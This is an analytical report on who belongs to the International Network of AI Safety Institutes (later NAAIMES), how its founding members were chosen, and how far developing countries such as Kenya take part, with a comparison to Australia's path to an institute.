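# Membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the Participation of Developing Countries

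## AI safety institutes and the network they formed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI systems and try to agree on how to test them well. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them. The members launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025. The membership has not grown since the launch. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) account of a July 2026 meeting, lists the same ten members.

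Three questions therefore remain open: which countries can join the Network, on what terms, and how useful membership is to a poorer country. These questions are easier to understand with some knowledge of the institutes, because the Network consists of little more than the institutes' meetings and joint work.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI systems and develops the science of testing them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examines the three earliest, in the UK, the US and Japan. All three were technical bodies inside government that worked only on the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. An institute can test a company's unreleased model if the company agrees, and can tell ministers or the public what it found,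 but it cannot block the model's release.

Most of the institutes' work centres on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or how it behaves. An institute might give a model a set of tasks to find out how much it would help someone trying to break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sorts the institutes' work into research, testing and guidance. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, wanted each of these to strengthen the others. For instance, research should produce better tests, and test results should provide evidence for the guidance.

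Governments began creating AI safety institutes in 2023 because AI capabilities were growing fast and their officials included few people who could assess them. At the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, governments declared that the most capable general-purpose models posed particular risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. Companies ran safety tests too, but they had products to sell, and CSIS listed freedom from that financial interest as one advantage of a public institute.

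The UK was first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renaming it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turning it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November. The US announced its own institute the same month, Japan established one in February 2024, and Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute. The EU's AI Office, established in early 2024, does the testing work of an institute but also enforces the EU's AI Act, making it the only regulator among the Network's members.

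The institutes are small. In late 2024 CSIS put the typical annual budget at around $10 million and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30 people, with the UK's budget far larger at about £50 million. Araujo and colleagues collected criticisms of the institutes: that they specialised too narrowly and neglected matters such as bias or national competitiveness, duplicated the work of standards bodies, and were too close to the companies whose models they tested. The researchers also thought a later wave of institutes, with more interest in AI's benefits alongside its dangers, might appeal more to developing countries.

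### From the Seoul Statement to the San Francisco launch

At first the institutes cooperated in pairs. The US and the UK signed a memorandum in April 2024, for example, and the UK formed further partnerships with Canada and France. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024).

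The signatories promised little in the agreement. They stated an intent to make their technical methods compatible and listed steps that this "may include": sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations and data sets, and setting up shared technical resources. The Network appears only in the last paragraph, as a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The signatories did not define "key partner" or explain how a country might become one. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, described the agreement in firmer terms, with nations "committed" to launching a network together.

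The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the launch six months later. The initial members were nearly the Seoul signatories, without Germany and Italy and with Kenya added. They adopted a common text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), in which they described the Network as a "forum" and gave it four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
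- common best practices for testing, possibly with joint exercises;
- shared approaches to problems such as how to interpret test results;
- inclusion, meaning that members would share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development".

The members qualified each of these pledges with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The pledge on inclusion is the most relevant to developing countries. The members planned to engage other countries and hoped to build their capacity to take part in the science, but did not say that a country they engaged could expect to become a member.

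According to the official fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million at the launch to research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud. (NIST is the US standards agency that houses the American institute.) The funders did not pool the money. South Korea, for instance, committed $1.8 million a year to its own research programme, and the US designated $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for AI safety work in the countries USAID assisted.

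### Joint tests and written guidance

The members ran a joint test before they met. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents it as a proof of concept led by the US, UK and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's downloadable model, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, where a model makes things up about material it has been given. They learned mostly about method. NIST reported that small differences in how testers set up a test could change the score. This makes it hard to rely on another country's results, because two institutes with different scores for the same model cannot tell whether they disagree about the model or ran the test differently.

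Larger exercises followed. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one from February 2025, in which nine members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it and Kenya took part. The United States was the only member not listed as a participant. The same three countries led the next exercise, described in the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). It dealt with AI agents, which can plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

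In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the network's members agreed that evaluators should know what a test is for before they run it and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that holds in one setting may fail in another. They had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous capabilities, or on what to prioritize when money and staff are short.

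In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with a full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test other people's models, and intended it for businesses and governments both inside and outside the Network. It sets out the steps of an evaluation in order: define what the test should measure, choose an existing benchmark that measures it, get the model to perform at its real level, run the test, record the results and look for bugs. The scope is narrow for a group that began with safety. It covers only tests that software can grade, mostly tests of capability, and leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of whether a model makes a person better at a dangerous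 task. The members may return to these later, and they plan to give agents particular attention in the next round.

The guidance is not binding. It lists what evaluators "should" do, and neither member governments nor companies face a penalty for ignoring it. It could still gain force indirectly. Before the launch, CSIS pointed out that the EU's AI Office, which had to draw up codes of practice for the largest models, might borrow from the Network's work if that work was mature enough. A country outside the Network could then be affected by testing methods it had no part in writing.

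### How the Network is organised

NIST's fact sheet named the US institute as the first chair and left "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" for the members to discuss in San Francisco. The members do not seem to have adopted a charter since, at least not publicly. They have mostly met alongside large AI research conferences, in Vancouver in 2025, in San Diego that December, and in Seoul in July 2026. The Australian government's list of those present in Vancouver does not include Kenya.

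The UK became "Network Coordinator" after the San Diego meeting. The UK government announced the role on 9 December 2025 in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI said the coordinator would lead the work of turning members' discussions into detailed guidance in 2026. Neither account explains how the members chose a coordinator, how long the term runs, or whether the role replaces that of chair.

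The founding texts and later announcements contain nothing about a secretariat, membership dues, voting rules or legal status. This is weak evidence that none exist, since the members may have private arrangements, but it fits what outside analysts found just before the launch. CSIS noted that the Seoul signatories had set no rules on leadership or voting, which left the members as equals who acted by consensus or opted in to particular projects. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found no formal procedure for making decisions or settling who was eligible. They saw the Network more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right, and they proposed creating a secretariat. A government that wants to join therefore has no published criteria to meet and no obvious office to apply to.

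### The change of name

The members dropped both "safety" and "institutes" from the Network's name in December 2025. The UK government said the new name reflected the Network's "evolving priorities", as members wanted the science of measurement and evaluation to keep pace with the technology. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called trust the foundation of progress. Nobody in the announcement explained why "safety" had been removed, but the trade press noticed at once, and MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

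Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gave the American account. It credits the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the US institute is now called, with founding the Network, and says the centre took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This rationale differs from the British references to shared trust, and even more from the 2024 mission statement, which aimed to spread the benefits of AI among countries at all stages of development.

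It is hard to tell how much the network's work has changed. Joint testing was always about measurement, and the members had moved on to testing agents before the network was renamed. But the stated purpose has shifted. In 2024 the members wrote about understanding risks and minimising harm, whereas the 2026 guidance opens with trust and "confident adoption". The December announcement also has nothing as explicit as the earlier pledge on inclusion, though the members have not publicly withdrawn that pledge, so it presumably stands.

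### Which members are developing countries

"Developing country" has no agreed meaning. Here it means a country that the World Bank classes as low-income or middle-income. The bank sorts economies each July by gross national income per person in the previous year, converted to US dollars with a method that smooths swings in exchange rates. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current thresholds, which apply until the end of June 2027. Economies with up to $1,175 per person are low-income, those with $1,176 to $4,635 are lower-middle-income, those with $4,636 to $14,375 are upper-middle-income, and those above that are high-income.

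The World Bank's country list for the year to June 2026 classes Kenya as a lower-middle-income economy and the other eight member countries as high-income. The EU has no entry as a bloc, but all 27 of its states are high-income. The July 2026 update did not change these classifications. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), only six economies moved group (Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Togo and Viet Nam), and none of them belongs to the Network.

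So one of the Network's ten members is a developing country, while the list for the year to June 2026 had 129 low-income and middle-income economies. These include India, which is in the same income group as Kenya, and China, an upper-middle-income economy whose companies build some of the most capable AI models in the world. Because the test is based on income, a country can count as developing without being short of AI expertise.

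## How members have been admitted

All ten members of the Network are founding members, and no country appears to have joined since. The only evidence on how a government becomes a member therefore dates from 2024, when a list of eleven signatories in Seoul was followed by a slightly different list of ten members in San Francisco.

### From eleven signatories to ten members

The eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement were Germany, Italy and all of the later members except Kenya. The Australian Government counted 28 countries and the EU as participants at the summit, so 18 countries attended without signing. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the launch of the Network during the summit, and for the next few months signing seemed to be how countries would become members. CSIS regarded Germany and Italy as potential members because they had signed.

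The list of members changed in September 2024. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said their departments would host the first meeting on 20 and 21 November. The list now included Kenya but not Germany or Italy. There is no public evidence that Kenya took a place meant for either country, although CSIS's statement that Kenya would "instead be the final member" at that stage suggests a substitution. The organisers do not seem to have explained why they included Kenya or left out Germany and Italy.

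As Adan and colleagues noted before the launch, Germany and Italy would take part only through the EU's membership, which gives them less than a seat of their own would. In the mission statement, published in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the European Commission represents the EU, and the Commission's AI Office does the technical work. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the EU, while each member state remains responsible for its own national security. Much of what safety institutes test for, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, is a matter of national security. The EU's seat also doesn't explain by itself why Germany and Italy lack their own seats, because France is an EU state and has one.

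The United States seems to have invited the members. Raimondo announced the Network in May, she and Blinken announced the members in September, their departments hosted the launch, and the US institute became chair. TIME described the nine nations and the Commission as "brought together" by the two departments. This suggests that Washington had at least the final say on the list. It is not public whether it chose Kenya on its own or consulted the other signatories first.

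### What a government needed to bring

A country did not need an AI safety institute to become a member. During 2024, the organisers and members gave three different, loose descriptions of the bodies that qualified.

The first description is in the Seoul Declaration, the broader agreement to which the Seoul Statement is an annex. In the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the signatories supported efforts to create or expand "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", and wanted to build networks between them. This description covers regulators such as the EU's AI Office and research programmes that aren't part of an institute.

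The September announcement was somewhat stricter. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* quotes the two departments as expecting experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". By the launch, the requirement for a scientific office was gone. In the Government of Canada's copy of the mission statement, the members call themselves "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". An office can "facilitate" evaluation without running tests, so a government could send a policy team from a ministry if it had given that team a mandate for this work.

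The UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and the EU already had an institute or an equivalent when Raimondo and Blinken named the members, but the other five were at earlier stages. According to CSIS, Canada and South Korea had announced plans for institutes. France had not designated an official institute, but two research bodies, its national metrology laboratory (LNE) and its computer science institute (Inria), ran an evaluation programme. Australia and Kenya had neither an institute nor an announced plan for one, and CSIS took their inclusion as a hint that more institutes were coming.

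Germany would have qualified under the same wording. The German institute created in 2026 started as a small core drawn from two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. In 2024, Germany could presumably have nominated one of these agencies or a team in a ministry. The lack of an institute is therefore a poor explanation for Germany's absence, especially as Australia became a member without one.

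### What "initial members" promised

In its launch fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Commerce called the ten countries and blocs the Network's "initial members". Adan and colleagues took the word "initial" in the September announcement as a hint that the organisers wanted to expand, and CSIS's phrase "at this stage" suggests a similar reading. This reading was natural, but the organisers gave no timetable for expansion, no target number of members and no conditions for later applicants to meet.

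The Department of Commerce said that scientists from "non-Network governments" would join the San Francisco meeting, along with AI developers, academics and civil society leaders. It did not name those governments. A country could therefore take part in technical discussions without being a member. However, nobody described attendance as a step towards membership, and no guest government has publicly become a member since.

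No criteria or application procedure has followed, although Adan and colleagues proposed tiered membership to fill the gap. Neither the UK government's announcement of December 2025 nor AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting includes anything on how to join, and the UK has not said that its role as Network Coordinator extends to admissions.

### The list since the launch

The UK government's announcement of 9 December 2025 and AISI's list of 23 July 2026 both give the same ten names as the launch documents. The Network has no public register of members, so these lists come from announcements, and a government that quietly stopped taking part could remain on them for some time. But a new member would probably be listed, because the publicity would benefit both the member and the Network.

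The United States was the member most likely to leave, as its government changed two months after the launch. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says that the Trump administration gave the American institute a new mission in 2025, centred on national security, innovation and competitiveness. The US was nevertheless still listed as a member in July 2026.

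In November 2026, nine leaders and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This was an obvious occasion to announce an expansion of the Network, but the signatories announced no new member. They recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Only four of the nine governments belong to it: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. The other five are Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, which is a low-income country. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do so, outsiders will be able to use some of this work without joining the Network.

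There is no public sign that any country had joined or left by early December 2026. Several accounts suggest otherwise, and the errors are easy to trace:

- **Kenya did not join after the founding.** It was not among the Seoul signatories, so it looks like a late arrival to anyone who dates the Network from May 2024. But Raimondo and Blinken named it in September, and it helped launch the Network in November as one of the ten initial members.
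- **Australia did not join in 2025 or 2026.** The Australian Government agreed to the Seoul Statement in May 2024, and Australia has been on every member list since. The confusion probably comes from later events, such as the creation of its institute. Another is an agreement with the British institute, which ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* covers. That agreement is bilateral, and ADS, a British trade association, mentions the Network separately.
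- **The Network did not expand at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025.** Werner (2024), in *Global Collaboration on AI Safety Launched with Inaugural Convening in San Francisco*, added an update in September 2025 saying that the Network had "expanded membership" there. The official list published three months after that update has no new names.

### Countries outside the Network

Germany is the closest to joining. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, DE-AISI, and the government formally announced its establishment on 31 August. According to Wählisch, the plan drew wide attention during a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, against German banks. The institute now operates from Berlin as a "virtual" body staffed by the two existing agencies. Its legal form, budget and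 long-term remit are unsettled, though Pralle and colleagues report proposals to fund it at €60 million to €75 million or more a year, comparable to the UK institute's funding.

Pralle and colleagues also write that joint statements with the UK and France indicate that DE-AISI is meant to become part of "the growing international network" of institutes. This may overstate Germany's progress. In the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the two governments agree to share good practice on evaluation, align research priorities and exchange expertise. Germany's digital minister welcomes a "growing international community of public-sector institutions". Neither government mentions the Network by name or says that Germany has asked to join. The French agreement similarly links the German institute with its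 French counterpart, INESIA, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. Germany is building bilateral ties like those the first institutes had before the Network existed, and these may lead to membership or may be enough without it.

Less is known about the other candidates. India has an institute but is still not a member. Kore and Dhawan report in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that Brazil announced an institute focused on environmental applications at the Paris summit in February 2025. Such an institute might have little in common with bodies that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Kore and Dhawan also include Israel in a "second wave" of countries where institutes were emerging. This is weak evidence that Israel has an institute, because they put Germany in the same group more than a year before the German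 government decided to create one.

The United Arab Emirates and China seem to be outside the network for different reasons. Adan and colleagues named both as countries whose AI development was close to the frontier, and cited their absence as a reason to expand the network. They expected the US and its allies to be reluctant to admit China because they might see it as a rival. China had attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, so its government had been willing to discuss AI safety with them. The UAE is a US partner and faces no comparable obstacle, but there is no public record of an Emirati safety institute or of a bid to join. Italy signed the Seoul Statement but has shown no public sign of following Germany.

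### Testing five possible rules

Because there are no published criteria, an outsider can only guess at a rule and check whether the list of members fits it. The table compares five guesses with the list, and two of them need definitions. A country counts as home to a frontier developer if a company based there signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at the Seoul summit. This definition is generous, since it includes Canada because of Cohere, France because of Mistral AI, and the UK because of Google DeepMind, which has an American owner. A country counts as a formal US ally if it belongs to NATO or if the US has designated it a "major non-NATO ally", a legal status that brings military and financial privileges but no promise of defence.

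| Country or bloc | Member | Signed Seoul Statement | Institute or equivalent in September 2024 | Home to a frontier developer | High income | Formal US ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Planned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most states |
| France | Yes | Yes | Programme only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
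| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Planned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Germany | No | Yes | No; has one now | No | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | No | Yes | None known | No | Yes | Yes |
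| India | No | No | No; has one now | No | No | No |
| Brazil | No | No | No; announced in 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Israel | No | No | No; plans reported later | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | None known | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the five is a consistent rule for admission. Signing the Seoul Statement comes closest, since nine of the ten members signed it. However, Kenya was admitted without signing, and Germany and Italy signed but are not members, unless one counts the EU's seat as theirs.

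Having an institute explains membership less well. Canada, France, South Korea, Australia and Kenya all became members without a finished institute. India and Germany have created institutes since September 2024 and are still not members. No non-member in the table had an institute in that month, so a government might have thought then that creating one would be enough to get in.

Requiring members to have a frontier developer would be sensible for a group that tests frontier models, because a government can more easily get access to a model if the developer is under its jurisdiction. But Australia, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, which are members, don't meet even the generous version of this criterion, while China and the UAE, which are not members, do. A strict version would exclude almost everyone. CSIS noted in 2024 that nearly all the developers of models above the EU's threshold for special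 obligations (10<sup>25</sup> computing operations) were American.

Kenya is the only member that does not meet the income criterion. This pattern is weaker evidence for the criterion than it seems, because nine of the ten members came from the eleven Seoul signatories, all of which were rich. The selection for wealth therefore happened in May 2024 or earlier, when governments decided who would sign. High income is also not enough for entry, since Germany, Italy, Israel and the UAE are high-income but not members, as are dozens of countries not in the table.

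Alignment with the United States might explain Kenya's admission. President Biden designated Kenya a major non-NATO ally in June 2024, after the Seoul summit and before the announcement that added Kenya to the Network. Singapore has no such status but is a close defence partner of the US, and no member is an American rival. This pattern is suggestive but not strong evidence, because most of the countries that had shown an early interest in AI safety were already American allies, and the US was the host. The US also did not include many of its allies, such as Brazil and Israel, which have the same status as Kenya, and Germany and Italy, which are in NATO.

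Combining the criteria gives a better account of the 2024 membership. The organisers started with the Seoul signatories, all of which were on good terms with Washington. They accepted almost any government office as a national representative and added one African partner, Kenya. This accounts for every member, but it doesn't explain why Germany and Italy had no seats of their own, or why Kenya was added when other friendly developing countries were not. Those two decisions look like particular diplomatic choices that no general criterion in the table would have predicted.

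This account also covers only how the founders joined, so it is of little use to a new applicant. It is too late to sign the Seoul Statement before the launch, and the government that drew up the first list of members no longer coordinates the group. The list has not changed, but that does not prove that the members are keeping others out. No government has publicly reported being refused, so few may have applied.

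Germany may be the first test, but its admission would reveal little about poorer countries' prospects, because Germany is a rich US ally that signed the Seoul Statement and now has an institute. Admitting India or Brazil would be much more informative. Neither signed the statement and neither is a high-income country, so the members would have to admit them on other grounds, which they might have to explain.

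## Kenya and Australia: members before they had an institute

Kenya and Australia were the two founding members with neither an AI safety institute nor an announced plan for one. Kenya sent a presidential envoy to the launch, and Australia left its membership to officials in its industry department. Two years later, Australia has an institute with a budget and permanent staff. Kenya has a national AI strategy, a draft policy and a new university AI centre, but no known government body that tests advanced models. Australia has also done more in the Network than Kenya, as far as outsiders can tell. Much of Australia's work came before its institute existed, so the institute probably does not fully explain the difference.

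### Kenya's envoy

Philip Thigo, President William Ruto's special envoy on technology, led Kenya's delegation in San Francisco. He calls Kenya a founding member in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the national broadcaster, KBC. *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, a report by the state-run Kenya News Agency, also names him as the delegation's leader. Both reports stress that Kenya was the only African country in the group.

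Thigo is a diplomat, and there is no public sign that he has a laboratory or testing team. The mission statement is worded loosely enough to allow this, but in it the network also describes all its institutes and offices as "technical organisations", which is a poor description of an envoy's office.

The only public reasons for Kenya's inclusion are those Thigo gave for taking part. He told Kenyans that the Network would help countries share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". The Americans had already said almost the same thing, with NIST reporting that the US hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". Thigo made the general case for the Network but didn't say what Kenya in particular would contribute or gain.

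Still, without Kenya, the members' promise to include countries at every level of development would have come only from rich states. Kenya is also active in AI diplomacy. In December 2025 it led UN member states in adopting the first global resolution to connect AI governance with environmental sustainability, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. This came a year after the launch, so it can't explain why the organisers chose Kenya. A few good diplomats can achieve a result like this, but they would find it harder to influence a group that mostly produces test results and technical guidance.

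Kenya has still done some technical work. It took part in the joint exercise of February 2025, when members tested models in several languages, including Kiswahili. In San Francisco it also agreed with the other members on six principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI. According to KBC, assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve many stakeholders. Reproducibility is the most demanding of these for a member without a testing team, because such a member can read another institute's results but cannot rerun the tests to check them.

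### Kenya's plans at home

The Kenyan government launched its National AI Strategy 2025–2030 in March 2025, four months after the San Francisco meeting. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, summarises the strategy, which rests on digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Its aims are largely economic. The government wants Kenya to become a hub for AI innovation, with affordable infrastructure and locally developed models.

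Kenya's government treats AI safety mainly as a matter of governance. It wants to guard against misuse and unintended harm while promoting the technology. It plans to start with light regulation and pass an AI law as the technology matures in Kenya. It also plans to use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under official supervision, to learn what the permanent rules should be. These measures deal with how people develop and use AI in Kenya. They would not require the government to test new frontier models itself, as safety institutes do, to find out whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

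The government's plans became more detailed in 2026 but still did not include a safety institute. On 30 June the Cabinet set up a standing committee to steer the strategy and coordinate AI policy across ministries. An AI Bill and a draft AI policy also came out that year. The draft policy would create a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat in the ICT ministry and technical working groups. CIPIT does not describe any of these as a testing body. One of the working groups might take on testing later, but the whole structure is meant to coordinate AI efforts that the government's own strategy had described as fragmented.

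At a meeting at Daystar University in September, Emmanuel Kata, secretary of the government's ICT Security Directorate, said that officials were still validating Kenya's draft AI policy (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). Public participation would begin only after the Principal Secretary and the Cabinet Secretary had approved the draft.

The government's representative at the meeting on the findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, was Kata, a security official from the ICT side. Thigo led Kenya's delegation to the Network, the ICT ministry launched the strategy, and a Cabinet committee now coordinates policy. Several Kenyan offices therefore deal with some part of AI safety, but none is known to be responsible for testing models.

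Kenya has other AI initiatives that a reader could mistake for a safety institute. The "inaugural" AI institute that Mboyah describes in *Kenya's Inaugural AI Institute to Advance Innovation, Research* belongs to the African Centre for Technology Studies, a think tank in Nairobi. Kenyan and German officials have also discussed a Centre of African Excellence for Applied Artificial Intelligence. When Onyeagoro (2026) reported on it in February, the talks were preliminary and the centre's purpose was research, education and innovation. Responsible governance was on the agenda, but there was no mention of testing frontier models.

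The most relevant of these bodies is the Artificial Intelligence Centre of Excellence for Capacity Building in Africa at JKUAT, a Kenyan public university, which says Thigo set it up in December 2025. The university calls the centre Kenya's national AI hub, and in July 2026 it joined a new UN-supported network of AI centres that aims to reduce the global gap in AI capacity. So Kenya's representative in the Network did help build an institution after the launch, but it is for training and development and doesn't give Kenya a team that can run the Network's tests. That focus fits the national strategy, and it may well be the better use of scarce money for a country that wants, as Thigo told The Standard, to move from using technology to creating it.

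As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Kenyan government had created an AI safety institute or set a date for one.

### Who attended the Network's meetings

Published accounts confirm Kenya's presence at only one of the five meetings the members held or planned between November 2024 and July 2026, and Australia's at two.

| Meeting | Kenya | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Present | Present |
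| Vancouver, July 2025 | Not on Australia's list of those present | Present |
| San Diego, December 2025 | Not known | Planned to attend |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not known; officials attended a separate event in the city | Not known |
| Seoul, July 2026 | Not known | Not known |

The evidence that Kenya missed Vancouver is fairly good. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that it had joined representatives from eight other members, and it named every member except Kenya. The department also published a group photograph with the names of nine people, the same as the number of delegations, and Thigo is not among them.

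A second source neither confirms nor contradicts this. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, Yoo (2025) interviewed the head of the South Korean institute after the meeting and referred to a "10-member" network. That number counts members rather than attendees, and Yoo had already used the phrase before the meeting in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (Yoo, 2025). A Kenyan official may have joined remotely or attended only part of the meeting, but the simplest reading of the Australian account is that Kenya sent nobody.

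The department described Vancouver as a meeting of the Network's directors, and Kenya had no director to send because it had no institute. This can't be the whole explanation, because Australia had no institute then either, yet it sent Chelle Adamson, an official from the industry department.

The members discussed more than science in Vancouver, so any member that was absent would have missed at least one of the conversations behind the decisions on the Network's name and leadership. The South Korean official told Yoo that the members had considered changing the name but that some had blocked it. The official also said that the UK would take over the leadership from the US after November. Both changes followed in December.

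There is no public list of the delegations that attended the San Diego meeting. The UK government's announcement named all ten members, including Kenya, but only to explain what the Network was. NIST wrote that the US institute had "hosted Network members" without saying which. Australia is more likely than Kenya to have attended, but only because Australian officials had told their ministers beforehand that the country would take part.

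The New Delhi meeting is similar. AISI said in advance that the members would meet there during the India AI Impact Summit, but did not say who was coming. Kenya was interested in the summit. Thigo's office co-hosted a preparatory event in Nairobi on 30 January, according to High Commission of India in Nairobi's *HC’s Speech during AI Summit Pre-event* (2026). Kenyan government representatives were also in New Delhi on 17 February for a conference on AI governance, which Global Network Initiative's *On the Eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) covers. That conference was not a Network meeting, but Kenya had people in the city who could have attended one.

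In the account of Seoul, AISI credited three papers on open problems in evaluation to individual members. Singapore wrote about how to test whole AI systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to prioritise when resources are limited. The last would have been a natural subject for Kenya, but neither Kenya nor Australia received credit for a paper.

Kenya is still on the list of members, and this evidence does not show that it has dropped out. The organisers usually publish that list instead of an attendance record, so readers cannot tell how active any member is. A government can therefore look like an active member for years without sending anyone.

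### Australia before its institute

Australia's industry department handled its membership from the start, and the department had technical help. In the joint exercise on AI agents that the members published in time for Vancouver, Australia contributed to both the half that Singapore led and the half that the UK led. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits four organisations with the technical contributions:

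- Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency, CSIRO;
- the Gradient Institute, a research organisation that works on AI safety;
- Mileva Security Labs;
- the AI institute of the University of New South Wales (UNSW).

Officials kept up relations with the other members and brought in outside researchers for the experiments, so they could take part in tests they may not have had the skills to run themselves. Australia also co-led a research agenda with Canada on managing the risks of AI-generated content, one of the three topics the members had chosen in San Francisco.

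This arrangement worked well enough that the Network cannot have forced Australia to create an institute, but it did create some pressure, because supporters of an institute could cite Australia's existing membership. When the government announced the institute, the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre in Sydney, said the decision confirmed Australia's 2024 commitment to join the Network. Officials made a similar argument in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal briefings that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law. They told ministers that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitment to work with other countries on AI safety, and cited the declarations Australia had signed at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits.

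### A small institute inside a department

Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, his assistant minister for technology, announced the institute on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they said it would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, advise where laws needed updating, coordinate the government's response to risks, and work with the Network. They also said the government would make sure the institute could "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law".

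That last promise was not kept in any strong form. By February 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was telling ministers that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. The institute would not advise the public directly either, because a separate body, the National AI Centre, would turn its findings into guidance for businesses and the public.

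The institute is a branch of the department. According to the February briefing, it has four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks tracks new developments and the harms that AI is already causing.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and does research on safety.
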